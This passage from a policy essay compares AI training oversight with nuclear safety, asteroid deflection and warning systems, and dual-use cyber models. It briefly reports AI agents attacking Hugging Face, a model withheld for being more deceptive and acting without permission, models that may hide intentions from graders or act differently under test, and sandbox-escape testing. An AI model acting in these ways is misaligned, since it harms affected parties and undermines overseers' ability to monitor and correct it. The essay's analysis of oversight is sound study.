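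After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also tightened its rules for training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when an automatic grader judges that it has succeeded. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it looked for evidence in smaller ones. Scaling up gradually is sensible, but it still relies on extrapolating from earlier results, as the Bravo designers did when they changed the fuel after seeing a fusion device work.

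On 28 September OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

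The proposal has three technical layers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Alignment training is supposed to make the model behave as intended. Containment keeps it inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Monitoring is supposed to catch whatever gets past the other two. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

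These layers resemble a reactor's barriers, so it matters how many causes of failure they share. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If the automatic grader used in training could also read it, the model might learn to leave its intentions out, and alignment and monitoring would then fail together. OpenAI therefore recommends in its guidelines that the reasoning be hidden from such graders. The company has been less careful about another shared cause. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and models with similar training may overlook the same flaws.

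The people who approve a training run can also have a common weakness. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, says several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. These vetoes are unlikely to fail independently, because the managers all work for a company that loses money when training stops. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help engineers estimate the risk of disaster, because they need records of single safeguards failing, which happens much more often than disasters do.

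By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to an interview that thezvi quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release, but outsiders can't tell from it how many dangerous models the reviews would miss.

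### Which nuclear conditions are missing

Nuclear safety assessment relies on known physics, records of past failures, designs that change slowly and a regulator that can say no.

In the ignition study, Teller and his colleagues could use physics to put an upper limit on the energy from a collision, but no theory of AI yet puts an upper limit on what a larger model will be able to do. On 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed capability limits that a developer could cross only after proving it had adequate safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that they want to base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify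 OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity would therefore be a poor basis for a legal limit unless an independent body measured it.

Failure records are more useful when designs are stable. A valve's history helps predict its future because next year's valve is nearly the same. OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model behaved worse, so a good record for one model is weak evidence about the next. Failure records are more useful for sandboxes, network barriers and automatic shutdowns, which change more slowly and use ordinary engineering, although a model, unlike a leaking pipe, can search for a way around a barrier.

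The lack of a regulator is more a political problem than a technical one. Three American agencies issued guidance in October saying that developers should start or resume a training run only if their senior leaders accept the risk. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance also recommends outside auditors, but companies may ignore all of it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could agree on common tests but would still depend on the companies it judged. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. But OpenAI's December proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce its capability limits.

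The rule that a developer must prove safety before a dangerous test can apply to AI, but regulators should not yet accept a single figure for the risk of catastrophe. A regulator should require a safety case before the largest training runs and have the power to refuse it. It could ask for figures that outsiders can check, such as how many planted violations the monitors catch, how often test attacks escape the sandbox and how many of these failures have a common cause. The case should rely mainly on containment until developers understand alignment much better. If developers could predict a new model's failures from smaller models for several generations in a row, numerical goals like those for reactors would become reasonable. If test attacks regularly defeated containment and monitoring together, developers could not honestly make a safety case, and the rule would prohibit them from starting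 the run.

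## Asteroid deflection and the decision to build a protection that can also do harm

A regulator that refuses a dangerous training run gives up only the benefits of the new model. Refusing a protective technology is harder, because it leaves people exposed to the danger the technology would have stopped. Asteroid deflection is a good case because astronomers have measured the natural danger unusually well, and because two of them argued in 1994 that people would be safer if the defence were not built until it was needed.

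### How to move an asteroid

A small push is enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth if it comes early. Changing the asteroid's speed along its path changes how long it takes to go round the Sun, so with every orbit it drifts further from where it would have been. The drift is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the push. A change of 1 cm per second, made ten years before a collision, moves the asteroid by about 9,500 km, more than the Earth's radius of 6,400 km.

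The simplest method is kinetic impact. A spacecraft hits the asteroid and adds its momentum to the asteroid's (Rivkin and Cheng, 2023, *Planetary defense with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission and prospects*).

A nuclear standoff explosion is far more powerful. The device explodes above the surface, its X-rays vaporise a thin layer of rock, and the escaping vapour pushes the asteroid the other way. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) warned that a single push of more than about 1 metre per second would break the asteroid apart. Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent approach was to use a series of smaller explosions and check the orbit after each. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that experts widely consider nuclear devices the only method now available for asteroids wider than 2 km or discovered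 at short notice. A 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, although lawyers could dispute whether it covers this use.

A gravity tractor is a heavy spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid for years and slowly pulls it off course by gravity alone. The force is so weak that engineers have done little to develop the idea.

### What DART achieved

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft of about 600 kg, into Dimorphos at about 6 km per second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. The choice of target was a precaution, because the gravity of Didymos holds Dimorphos and the impact could not send it towards the Earth (Space.com, *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard*).

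NASA's minimum goal was to shorten Dimorphos's orbital period by 73 seconds. Astronomers expected a change of about 7 minutes if the asteroid simply absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, but *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* reports a change of 33 minutes, give or take one. Debris flying off the asteroid added substantially to the spacecraft's push.

Engineers measure the extra push from debris with the momentum enhancement factor, β, which is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings. If β is 1, the debris adds nothing. The first estimate, in *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos*, ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 because nobody knew the mass of Dimorphos. At an assumed density of 2,400 kg per cubic metre, β was 3.61.

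Later work favours the low end. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, put the density at only about 1,540 kg per cubic metre, which would lower the earlier estimate to about 2.3. They also found that DART had changed the pair's speed around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second, the first such change ever measured. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, reconstructed the debris from images and got 2.13 without assuming a mass. In the solution they examined most closely, debris moving faster than 1 metre per second made up 4% of the ejected mass but supplied 71% of the extra push.

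The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft returned its first close images in November 2026. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater across the full width of Dimorphos, hundreds of boulders in orbit, and an asteroid that now tumbles chaotically. *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) calculates that 96% of the momentum of the boulders it tracked was directed south, which probably tilted the asteroid's orbit. Hera should also measure the mass of Dimorphos, which would test the estimates of β. Hera's mission scientist told Reuters that engineers need this kind of knowledge before they can use the technique on another asteroid (The Straits Times, *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, 2026).

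DART worked, but the size of its effect was hard to predict. A push twice as strong as planned usually makes the asteroid miss Earth by more, which is fine for a defender, but an attacker trying to steer an asteroid into Earth would probably miss after the same error.

DART also provides little evidence about deflecting large asteroids. An asteroid 1 km wide with a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre has a mass of about 10^12 kg. If β is 2, one DART would change its speed by about 7 micrometres per second, so a change of 1 cm per second would take well over a thousand such spacecraft. For now, any defence against asteroids of that size would have to be nuclear.

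### The deflection dilemma

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the fear of redirected asteroids to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro turned that fear into a policy argument in works including *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) and a book chapter with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan.

Sagan and Ostro accepted that pushing a harmless asteroid onto a collision course is harder than pushing a dangerous one off it, but not by orders of magnitude. Their example was the asteroid 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could redirect to hit Earth in 2070. Few known asteroids could be used this way, but a complete survey would find many more, so the catalogue used to predict natural impacts would also help an attacker choose an asteroid as a weapon.

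They did not want to give up deflection for ever. A survey would probably give decades of warning, they argued, so governments could build the defence after finding a threat and lose almost nothing by waiting. If governments built it earlier, someone like Hitler might come to power in a country that had the technology.

The argument can be written as an inequality. If misuse would do as much damage as a natural impact, building a defence makes people safer only if

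*added chance of misuse < natural chance of impact × share of impacts prevented*

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 6,000 chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide will hit the Earth in an average century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none is on course to hit in the next hundred years. The undiscovered 5% leave a risk of 1 in 120,000 for the next century. A defence that works 90% of the time therefore reduces the overall risk only if it adds less than about a 1 in 133,000 chance of misuse (0.9 ÷ 120,000).

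| Natural risk per century | Share of impacts prevented | Misuse must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (Sagan and Ostro's odds) | 90% | 1 in 5,600 |
| 1 in 6,000 (Ord, average century) | 90% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 1 in 120,000 (Ord, next century) | 90% | 1 in 133,000 |
| 1 in 120,000 | 10% more than if governments wait | 1 in 1,200,000 |

Finding the asteroids has made the limit about 20 times stricter, because there is now much less risk for a defence to remove. The last row is closest to Sagan and Ostro's argument. If governments that waited for a warning could still stop 80% of impacts, having the defence ready would prevent only another 10%. Even 10% is probably too high, since no defence can stop an asteroid that astronomers don't find in time.

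The result is different for smaller asteroids. Rivkin and Cheng note that astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids wider than 140 metres, which are large enough to devastate a region. Sagan and Ostro expected a 200-metre object to hit about once in 10,000 years, or 1% a century. A defence that stopped half of these impacts would be worth having if the chance of equally harmful misuse was below 1 in 200 a century. Misuse could kill more people than a natural impact, because an attacker would choose a city and most natural impacts would hit the sea or thinly populated land. But even if misuse were 100 times as deadly, the limit would be 1 in 20,000, which is still far looser than for the large asteroids. Kinetic impactors of roughly DART's size suit these smaller asteroids but could not deflect one big enough to end civilisation.

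### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge argues that asteroids make poor weapons. They are slow, and a threat to destroy a country in several months or years is not much use in a crisis. A large impact would also harm the attacker, rivals could see the asteroid coming, and anyone with similar technology could push it away. Founders Pledge quotes a RAND study that found asteroid weapons "might be of only academic interest" to states that already have nuclear weapons. A group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons cheaper.

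Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is also harder than deflecting one away from it. Suppose an asteroid will pass the Earth at the distance of the Moon, about 60 times the Earth's radius. To make it hit, an attacker would have to move it about 60 times as far as a defender would move an asteroid heading for the Earth's centre, and get the distance right to within about 2%. After the DART test impact, scientists were unsure by a factor of two of β, the ratio of the momentum given to the asteroid to the momentum of the spacecraft. An attacker could correct the course with repeated explosions, as Sagan and Ostro proposed for defence, but this would take longer and give other countries more chances to notice.

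A deflection would be noticed only if someone were looking for it. Caleb Scharf points out in Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* that surveys concentrate on finding new asteroids rather than checking whether the roughly 30,000 known ones have changed course. Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million km away.

A forum version of the Founders Pledge article, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, considers an attacker who hijacks somebody else's deflection mission to avoid the cost of building one. Aiming is also easier if the asteroid is already heading for Earth, since the attacker only has to make the mission fail. But such missions will be extremely rare, and their operators can protect the controls.

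Kendal and colleagues say practical constraints have "mostly" discredited the worry that deflection technology could be used as a weapon. That seems right for governments choosing between weapons, but it doesn't show that the chance of misuse is below 1 in 133,000. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance this century that someone who controls the technology wants a global catastrophe, a 1 in 100 chance that such a person prefers an asteroid to other weapons, and a 1 in 100 chance that nobody stops the attack. The combined chance is one in a million, which is below the threshold. If each chance is 1 in 40 instead, the combined chance is 1 in 64,000, which is above it, and nobody can say with any confidence which set of guesses is closer to the truth.

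Kendal and colleagues worry more about accidents. A failed deflection could send an asteroid through a keyhole, a small region of space that would put it on course for a later impact. It could also shift the danger from one country to another. Early forecasts usually give a corridor of possible impact sites, which for 2024 YR4 at first included India. A partial push moves the impact point along that corridor. A government that protected its own territory this way might have to pay for damage to another country under the 1972 Liability Convention, but it would owe nothing if it had not acted.

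Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait still holds for standing nuclear defences against large asteroids, more because waiting does little harm than because misuse is likely. It does not hold for kinetic impactors, which address a more common threat and whose worst misuse would do less harm. DART is a good model for testing them because its target could not be knocked towards the Earth.

### The same inequality for AI that finds security flaws

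Baum calls a choice about whether to take a risk a "great downside dilemma" if success would greatly improve human life and failure could destroy civilisation. Whether to take the risk depends partly on how bad life would be without the technology. One of his examples is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet with reflective particles that last five to ten years. If a war stopped the supply of particles, temperatures would rise rapidly just when people were least able to cope. This protection can cause harm even if no one misuses it, because people come to depend on it.

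An AI model that finds security flaws in software raises a similar problem, because it helps attackers as well as defenders. In 2026, developers began restricting the most capable of these models so that selected defenders could use them first. In September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability and, Axios reported, gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

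For such a release, the equivalent of the natural risk is the damage that attackers would do anyway. This damage is large and happens every day, so the inequality is far less strict than for asteroids. Suppose attackers would cause $100 billion of damage over two years, and early access for defenders would prevent 30% of it. If a leak would add $150 billion of damage, early access is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below 20% (30 ÷ 150). But if a leak could cause a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, the chance would have to be below 0.03%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the worst thing an attacker could do with the model.

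The decision to build also depends on what would happen if the developer held back. Hardly anyone would be able to redirect asteroids if nobody developed the means, so a deflection programme is responsible for nearly all the misuse it makes possible. Hacking ability, by contrast, improves along with general programming ability, which every leading developer is pursuing. If attackers would get an equally good model three months later anyway, a leak adds only three months of damage, or about an eighth of the two-year total. But defenders also get only a three-month head start, so any repair that takes longer will not be finished before attackers have such a model.

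Several of these terms can be measured. Defenders can count the flaws a model finds and track how many they repair and how quickly. Insurers have figures for the cost of ordinary attacks, and researchers can track how soon freely available models catch up. The chance that someone steals the weights and the largest possible loss are much harder to estimate. The natural risk from asteroids is well known, so almost all the uncertainty there is about misuse. Evidence could settle more of the question for hacking models, provided developers published it.

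### Few actors and long warning

The case for building deflection technology is stronger if few countries have it and if asteroids can be detected long before impact. The Outer Space Institute (2023) lists early detection, cooperation between spacefaring states and a non-nuclear mission among the features of the best response. Sharing the technology is difficult even among a few countries. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the worry that foreign states could misuse shared technology, although a monopoly would leave all other countries dependent on one country's goodwill.

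The number of actors matters in opposite ways for asteroids and software. If several countries can move asteroids, more of them might misuse the ability, but any of them might also push a dangerous asteroid away, which is easier than aiming one. In software, an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so defenders have to repair all the important ones. This makes extra attackers harder to offset in software than with asteroids.

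A restricted release can stay small only for a while. If each organisation with access has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with 100. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit the damage from each failure by cutting off the account once it notices the problem, but it cannot recall stolen weights. Even without a theft, the ability may not stay with a few organisations for long, because Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models lag behind the most capable models by an average of three months.

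The condition of long warning is more clearly unmet. Attackers may already know about a flaw when defenders first hear of it, so defenders who wait for a threat before building a defence would often start after the attack. Comets are a closer comparison than asteroids, because Sagan and Ostro expected only a few months' warning of one from the outer solar system, too little to build a defence from nothing. They thought a defence that was always ready would be unaffordable and even more dangerous. AI developers can't avoid the problem by deciding against a standing defence, because the attacks have already started.

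### Developing protections first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general approach, differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, so that protections arrive before the dangers they guard against. Sagan and Ostro's plan follows this order, with telescopes first and the means of deflection later.

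Sorting technologies into protective and dangerous ones doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. The main objection is that people can't do it reliably, since even a telescope survey helps an attacker find a suitable asteroid. But the attacker still needs rockets and bombs to move it. In software, tools that write and test repairs similarly favour defenders, as do programming languages that prevent common memory errors. A tool that turns a software flaw into a working attack favours attackers, although defenders sometimes need one to prove that a flaw is serious.

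Besides choosing who gets a model first, developers could give defenders a service that returns a tested repair and keeps the attack code on the developer's servers. This would be like building kinetic impactors before nuclear devices, because the protection would be less capable of the worst misuse. Some attackers could still work out the flaw from a published repair, so the owners of hospitals and power grids would need to install repairs quickly. They would also need a way to keep operating if the developer withdrew the service, or they would face Baum's geoengineering problem.

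The rule of building a protection only if it removes more risk than it adds also applies to AI, but the added risk has to be measured against what attackers could soon do anyway and weighted by the worst damage they could cause. Sagan and Ostro's companion rule, to wait until a specific threat appears, fails for AI models that can hack because the warning is too short. Releasing these models only to defenders is reasonable while defenders can repair flaws faster than other models catch up. If most important flaws were still open when comparable models became public, the head start would have helped little, and developers should spend more on speeding up repairs. If someone stole the weights of a restricted model, the theft would be strong evidence that developers had underestimated the risk of misuse, and they should not train a more dangerous model until they could protect it.

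## Asteroid warnings and the decision to act on uncertain evidence

Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait for a specific threat works only if astronomers find the asteroid in time and governments are willing to act on an uncertain forecast. Astronomers now have an international system for issuing such forecasts, which faced its first real test in early 2025 with asteroid 2024 YR4.

### How astronomers issue a warning

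Survey telescopes photograph the sky each night, and software searches the images for points of light that move against the stars. Observatories send the positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them so that other telescopes can follow up. Three groups, at NASA, at the European Space Agency and in Italy, then independently calculate the orbit and publish the chance that the asteroid will hit the Earth. They usually look no more than 100 years ahead. Byers and Boley (2023) explain in *Planetary Defence* that small forces add up over time. For example, a rotating asteroid gives off more heat from its afternoon side than from its morning side, which slowly changes its orbit.

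Two bodies endorsed by the United Nations, both dating from 2014, respond to these forecasts. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space institutions and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could send a spacecraft. The two bodies' *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017) proposed three thresholds for action.

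| Action | Chance of impact | Time until impact | Asteroid's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Any | Over 10 metres |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Within 20 years | Over 20 metres |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Within 50 years | Over 50 metres |

The two bodies chose 1% because people can understand the figure and because it is a compromise between alarming them needlessly and warning them too late. They set the 20-metre limit after an object about 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. Mission planning starts at a lower probability than preparation on the ground, presumably because a spacecraft takes longer to prepare than an evacuation plan.

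The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By that principle, IAWN's threshold is too simple, because the same 1% applies to an asteroid that might break windows and one that might end civilisation.

### 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 two days after it passed Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, Borzych (2025) used interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails to reconstruct what happened next.

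| Date | Chance of impact in December 2032 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | Other telescopes confirm the discovery |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA's planetary defence staff alert a senior manager the next day |
| 27 January | 1% | All three groups agree that the chance has crossed the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the United Nations and SMPAG |
| 5 February | About 1.9% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
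| 18 February | 3.1% | The chance peaks |
| 20 February | Well below 1% | NASA's analysts expect no further rise |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had never warned of a possible asteroid impact outside an exercise before it issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). The notice described a corridor of possible impact sites that included northern South America and Africa. The United Nations passed it to member states the next day. On 4 February, IAWN (2025) agreed to send another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April. In its all-clear, IAWN (2025) gave the final chance of impact as one in 26,000.

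The probability rose for seven weeks although the asteroid was never going to hit. This is normal. Observations of an orbit always contain small errors, so a forecast for 2032 can only narrow the asteroid's position to a long, thin region. Suppose this region is 1,000,000 km long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The Earth is about 12,800 km wide, so if it lies in the region, the chance of impact is about 1.3%. New observations then shorten the region to 410,000 km. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%, because the observations have ruled out only positions where the asteroid would miss. If the region shrinks to 200,000 km, the chance rises to 6.4% if the Earth is still inside and falls to zero if it is not. The asteroid is actually more likely to be near the middle of the region than at its ends, so the chance falls over days rather than all at once.

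A real threat and a false alarm can look the same at first, but a false alarm is more likely. Suppose 1,000 asteroids each have a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth, and governments need to prepare on the ground once that chance reaches 10%. About 13 will hit, and the estimate for each of those has to pass 10% on its way to 100%. If the forecasts are accurate, at least one in ten of the asteroids that reach 10% will hit, so no more than about 130 can reach it. At least about 87% of warnings issued at 1.3% will therefore fade before governments need to prepare.

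2024 YR4 met all three of SMPAG's criteria, since it was probably about 60 metres wide. SMPAG treated the criteria as guidance and waited, because telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May and its members thought they would lose little time. But waiting risked more than they thought. NASA engineers later calculated that a scouting mission could in theory have launched in December 2025, and waiting until May would have used up three of the ten months available to prepare it. The analyst who led the work said nobody could currently prepare a mission that quickly. If the chance of impact had stayed above 1% until the asteroid faded, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 to observe it again, about four and a half years before the possible impact. SMPAG was right not to recommend a launch, but it could have started formal studies at little cost, and several teams did start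 informal ones.

The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico might have prevented most of the alarm over 2024 YR4, but the telescope had collapsed in 2020. According to the radar specialist Lance Benner, it would probably have shown early on that the asteroid would not hit Earth. The warning system also depended heavily on a few people. When wildfires closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January, one analyst kept its calculations for the asteroid going from his home in Idaho, though the two European groups were also still working.

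### Who could have ordered a mission

No one had clear authority to send a spacecraft to deflect 2024 YR4. Kendal and colleagues describe what the public saw as "a plan to make a plan", and point out that neither body can enforce its recommendations. Byers and Boley find no agreement on who would check the science, assess the risk or make the decision. *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* (Byers, Boley and Hook, 2023) suggests that the question "Who decides?" could matter more than the choice of mission.

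A group of legal experts advising SMPAG (2021) concluded that a state has a duty to try to protect its own people, within its means, but no particular duty to help others. The Security Council could authorise a mission, such as one using a nuclear explosive, that would otherwise break a treaty, but any permanent member could veto the authorisation. A General Assembly recommendation would not be binding.

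The law on warnings is clearer. The experts think a government that issues a careful forecast in good faith is not liable under international law if the asteroid misses, even if other countries have spent money preparing. A government may be liable for a deflection that goes wrong, so it is legally safer to warn than to deflect. The part of the system that issues warnings is also the part that has worked.

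### What the surveys bought

In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years, a project called the Spaceguard survey. It reached the goal by about 2011. Because of such searches, Ord's estimate of the risk from large asteroids is about 20 times lower for the next century than for an average one. The survey showed that the asteroids it found were not going to hit Earth, but it did not deflect any of them.

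Searching for asteroids was cheap. NASA's Inspector General reported in 2014 that the agency's annual budget for finding and studying near-Earth objects had risen from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million. At $4 million a year, a ten-year search would cost about $40 million, roughly an eighth of the cost of DART. This rough estimate leaves out telescopes that other organisations paid for.

Most smaller asteroids are still undiscovered, but Borzych reports that two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do. Warnings like the one for 2024 YR4 will probably become more common, and officials will have to keep taking them seriously even after a run of false alarms.

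### Who stands to lose from a warning

Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and Ackerman (2022) compared AI with four other global risks. Asteroids are the encouraging case, because officials learned to take them seriously. The other three, as GCRI summarises them, are less encouraging. In biotechnology, scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, but people still argue about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The race to build the first nuclear weapons suggests what a race to build AI could be like. The fossil fuel industry played down the dangers of global warming, and AI companies might play down the dangers of AI in the same way.

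Two general lessons help explain why asteroid warnings work. People's incentives and culture influence how they see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain, and efforts to reduce a risk often need the support of those who stand to lose. Hardly anyone loses money when a telescope finds an asteroid, but a warning about an AI model can delay a product worth billions of dollars, and the company that would lose the money usually has the best evidence. Comparing AI companies with fossil fuel companies is too harsh in one respect, since several AI companies have publicly called for more caution, though they still choose most of what outsiders see.

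### The equivalent system for AI

AI developers also have thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Each developer sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the rules, whereas the organizations that handle asteroid threats published their thresholds eight years before they first needed them. AI thresholds are also based on what a model can do rather than on the probability of disaster.

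Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sorted possible disasters into three grades in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). A "deviation" causes some harm, but less than the economic damage that American agencies use to define a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In "strict" loss of control, people cannot regain control. These grades are comparable to an asteroid's size. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was probably a deviation by this standard, but it may be a sign of more future danger than its direct damage suggests. Astronomers rate an asteroid by the harm it could do, and AI incidents need a similar rating.

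Independent evaluators could check each other's assessments of AI models, as the three groups that calculate asteroid orbits can. At the peak, those groups put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. They could check each other's results because they all had the same observations. Astronomers also learned to use two or three telescopes at a time so that they could spot an error in one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but a single team that needs the company's permission to publish would be a weak check. At least two teams should test the same model and be free to report what they find.

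Some laws now require developers to report incidents. California gives them 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. These deadlines don't help if the developer doesn't notice the incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). By contrast, the Minor Planet Center published the first positions of the asteroid 2024 YR4 about 12 hours after its discovery. AI companies could report faster if, as with asteroids, the law protected careful warnings that turned out to be wrong, while leaving companies liable for actual harm.

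### Does more observation settle the question?

SMPAG could wait because each new observation made the forecast more precise without changing the asteroid's orbit, an advantage that AI testing lacks.

Tests can become too easy to measure the most capable models. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the test gives only a lower limit on its ability.

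Longer tasks would help only for a while. If METR wanted 50 tasks that each take a skilled person a month, and paid three people to try each one, it would need 150 months of skilled work. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) in about 14 months, so the new tasks could be out of date soon after they were ready.

Testing can also change the behaviour being measured. Developers use test results to decide what to improve, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A public warning might lead one company to pause development and a rival to speed it up.

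Researchers also disagree about what they are forecasting, whereas the asteroid groups never had to argue about what would count as an impact. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, in 2050 if it arrives this century. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at about 60%. These forecasts are about different events, and the institute's definition is especially demanding because the AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The 18-year gap between the first two dates therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

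The same problem affects decisions. When Amodei and Zuckerberg disagreed about slowing down after the Hugging Face attack, they had no previously agreed threshold for judging whether the attack was serious enough to justify a slowdown.

The asteroid rule of agreeing on public thresholds before a warning arrives can be applied to AI with one change. If a test can no longer put an upper limit on a dangerous ability, the developer should have to treat the threshold as crossed and tell the government, as OpenAI did voluntarily when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. Thresholds should be stricter for worse outcomes, and each should name an official with the power to act, since the asteroid system still has no such official. SMPAG's practice of waiting for better data does not work for AI at present, but it would become reasonable if more testing brought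 separate teams closer to agreement about the same model. If developers crossed several thresholds and no government responded, the notification rule would have failed too.

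## Pesticides, nerve agents and the approval of products that resemble weapons

Officials receive warnings about a dangerous product after someone has made it, and often after someone has sold it. Pesticide law involves them earlier, because manufacturers need their approval before selling a pesticide. But chemists have turned failed pesticides into some of the deadliest weapons ever made, so governments needed separate rules for pesticides and weapons.

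### How insecticide research produced nerve agents

Chemists who design pesticides aim for selective toxicity but rarely achieve it fully. Fisher, Winik and colleagues point out in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (1994) that many of the most useful pesticides are toxic to a broad range of species.

Insects and people both use acetylcholine to carry signals between nerve cells, and both need an enzyme to clear it away afterwards. Many insecticides block that enzyme, so the insect's nerves can't stop firing, and a large enough dose does the same to a person. Malathion is safer for people than most insecticides of this kind because mammals break it down much faster than insects do.

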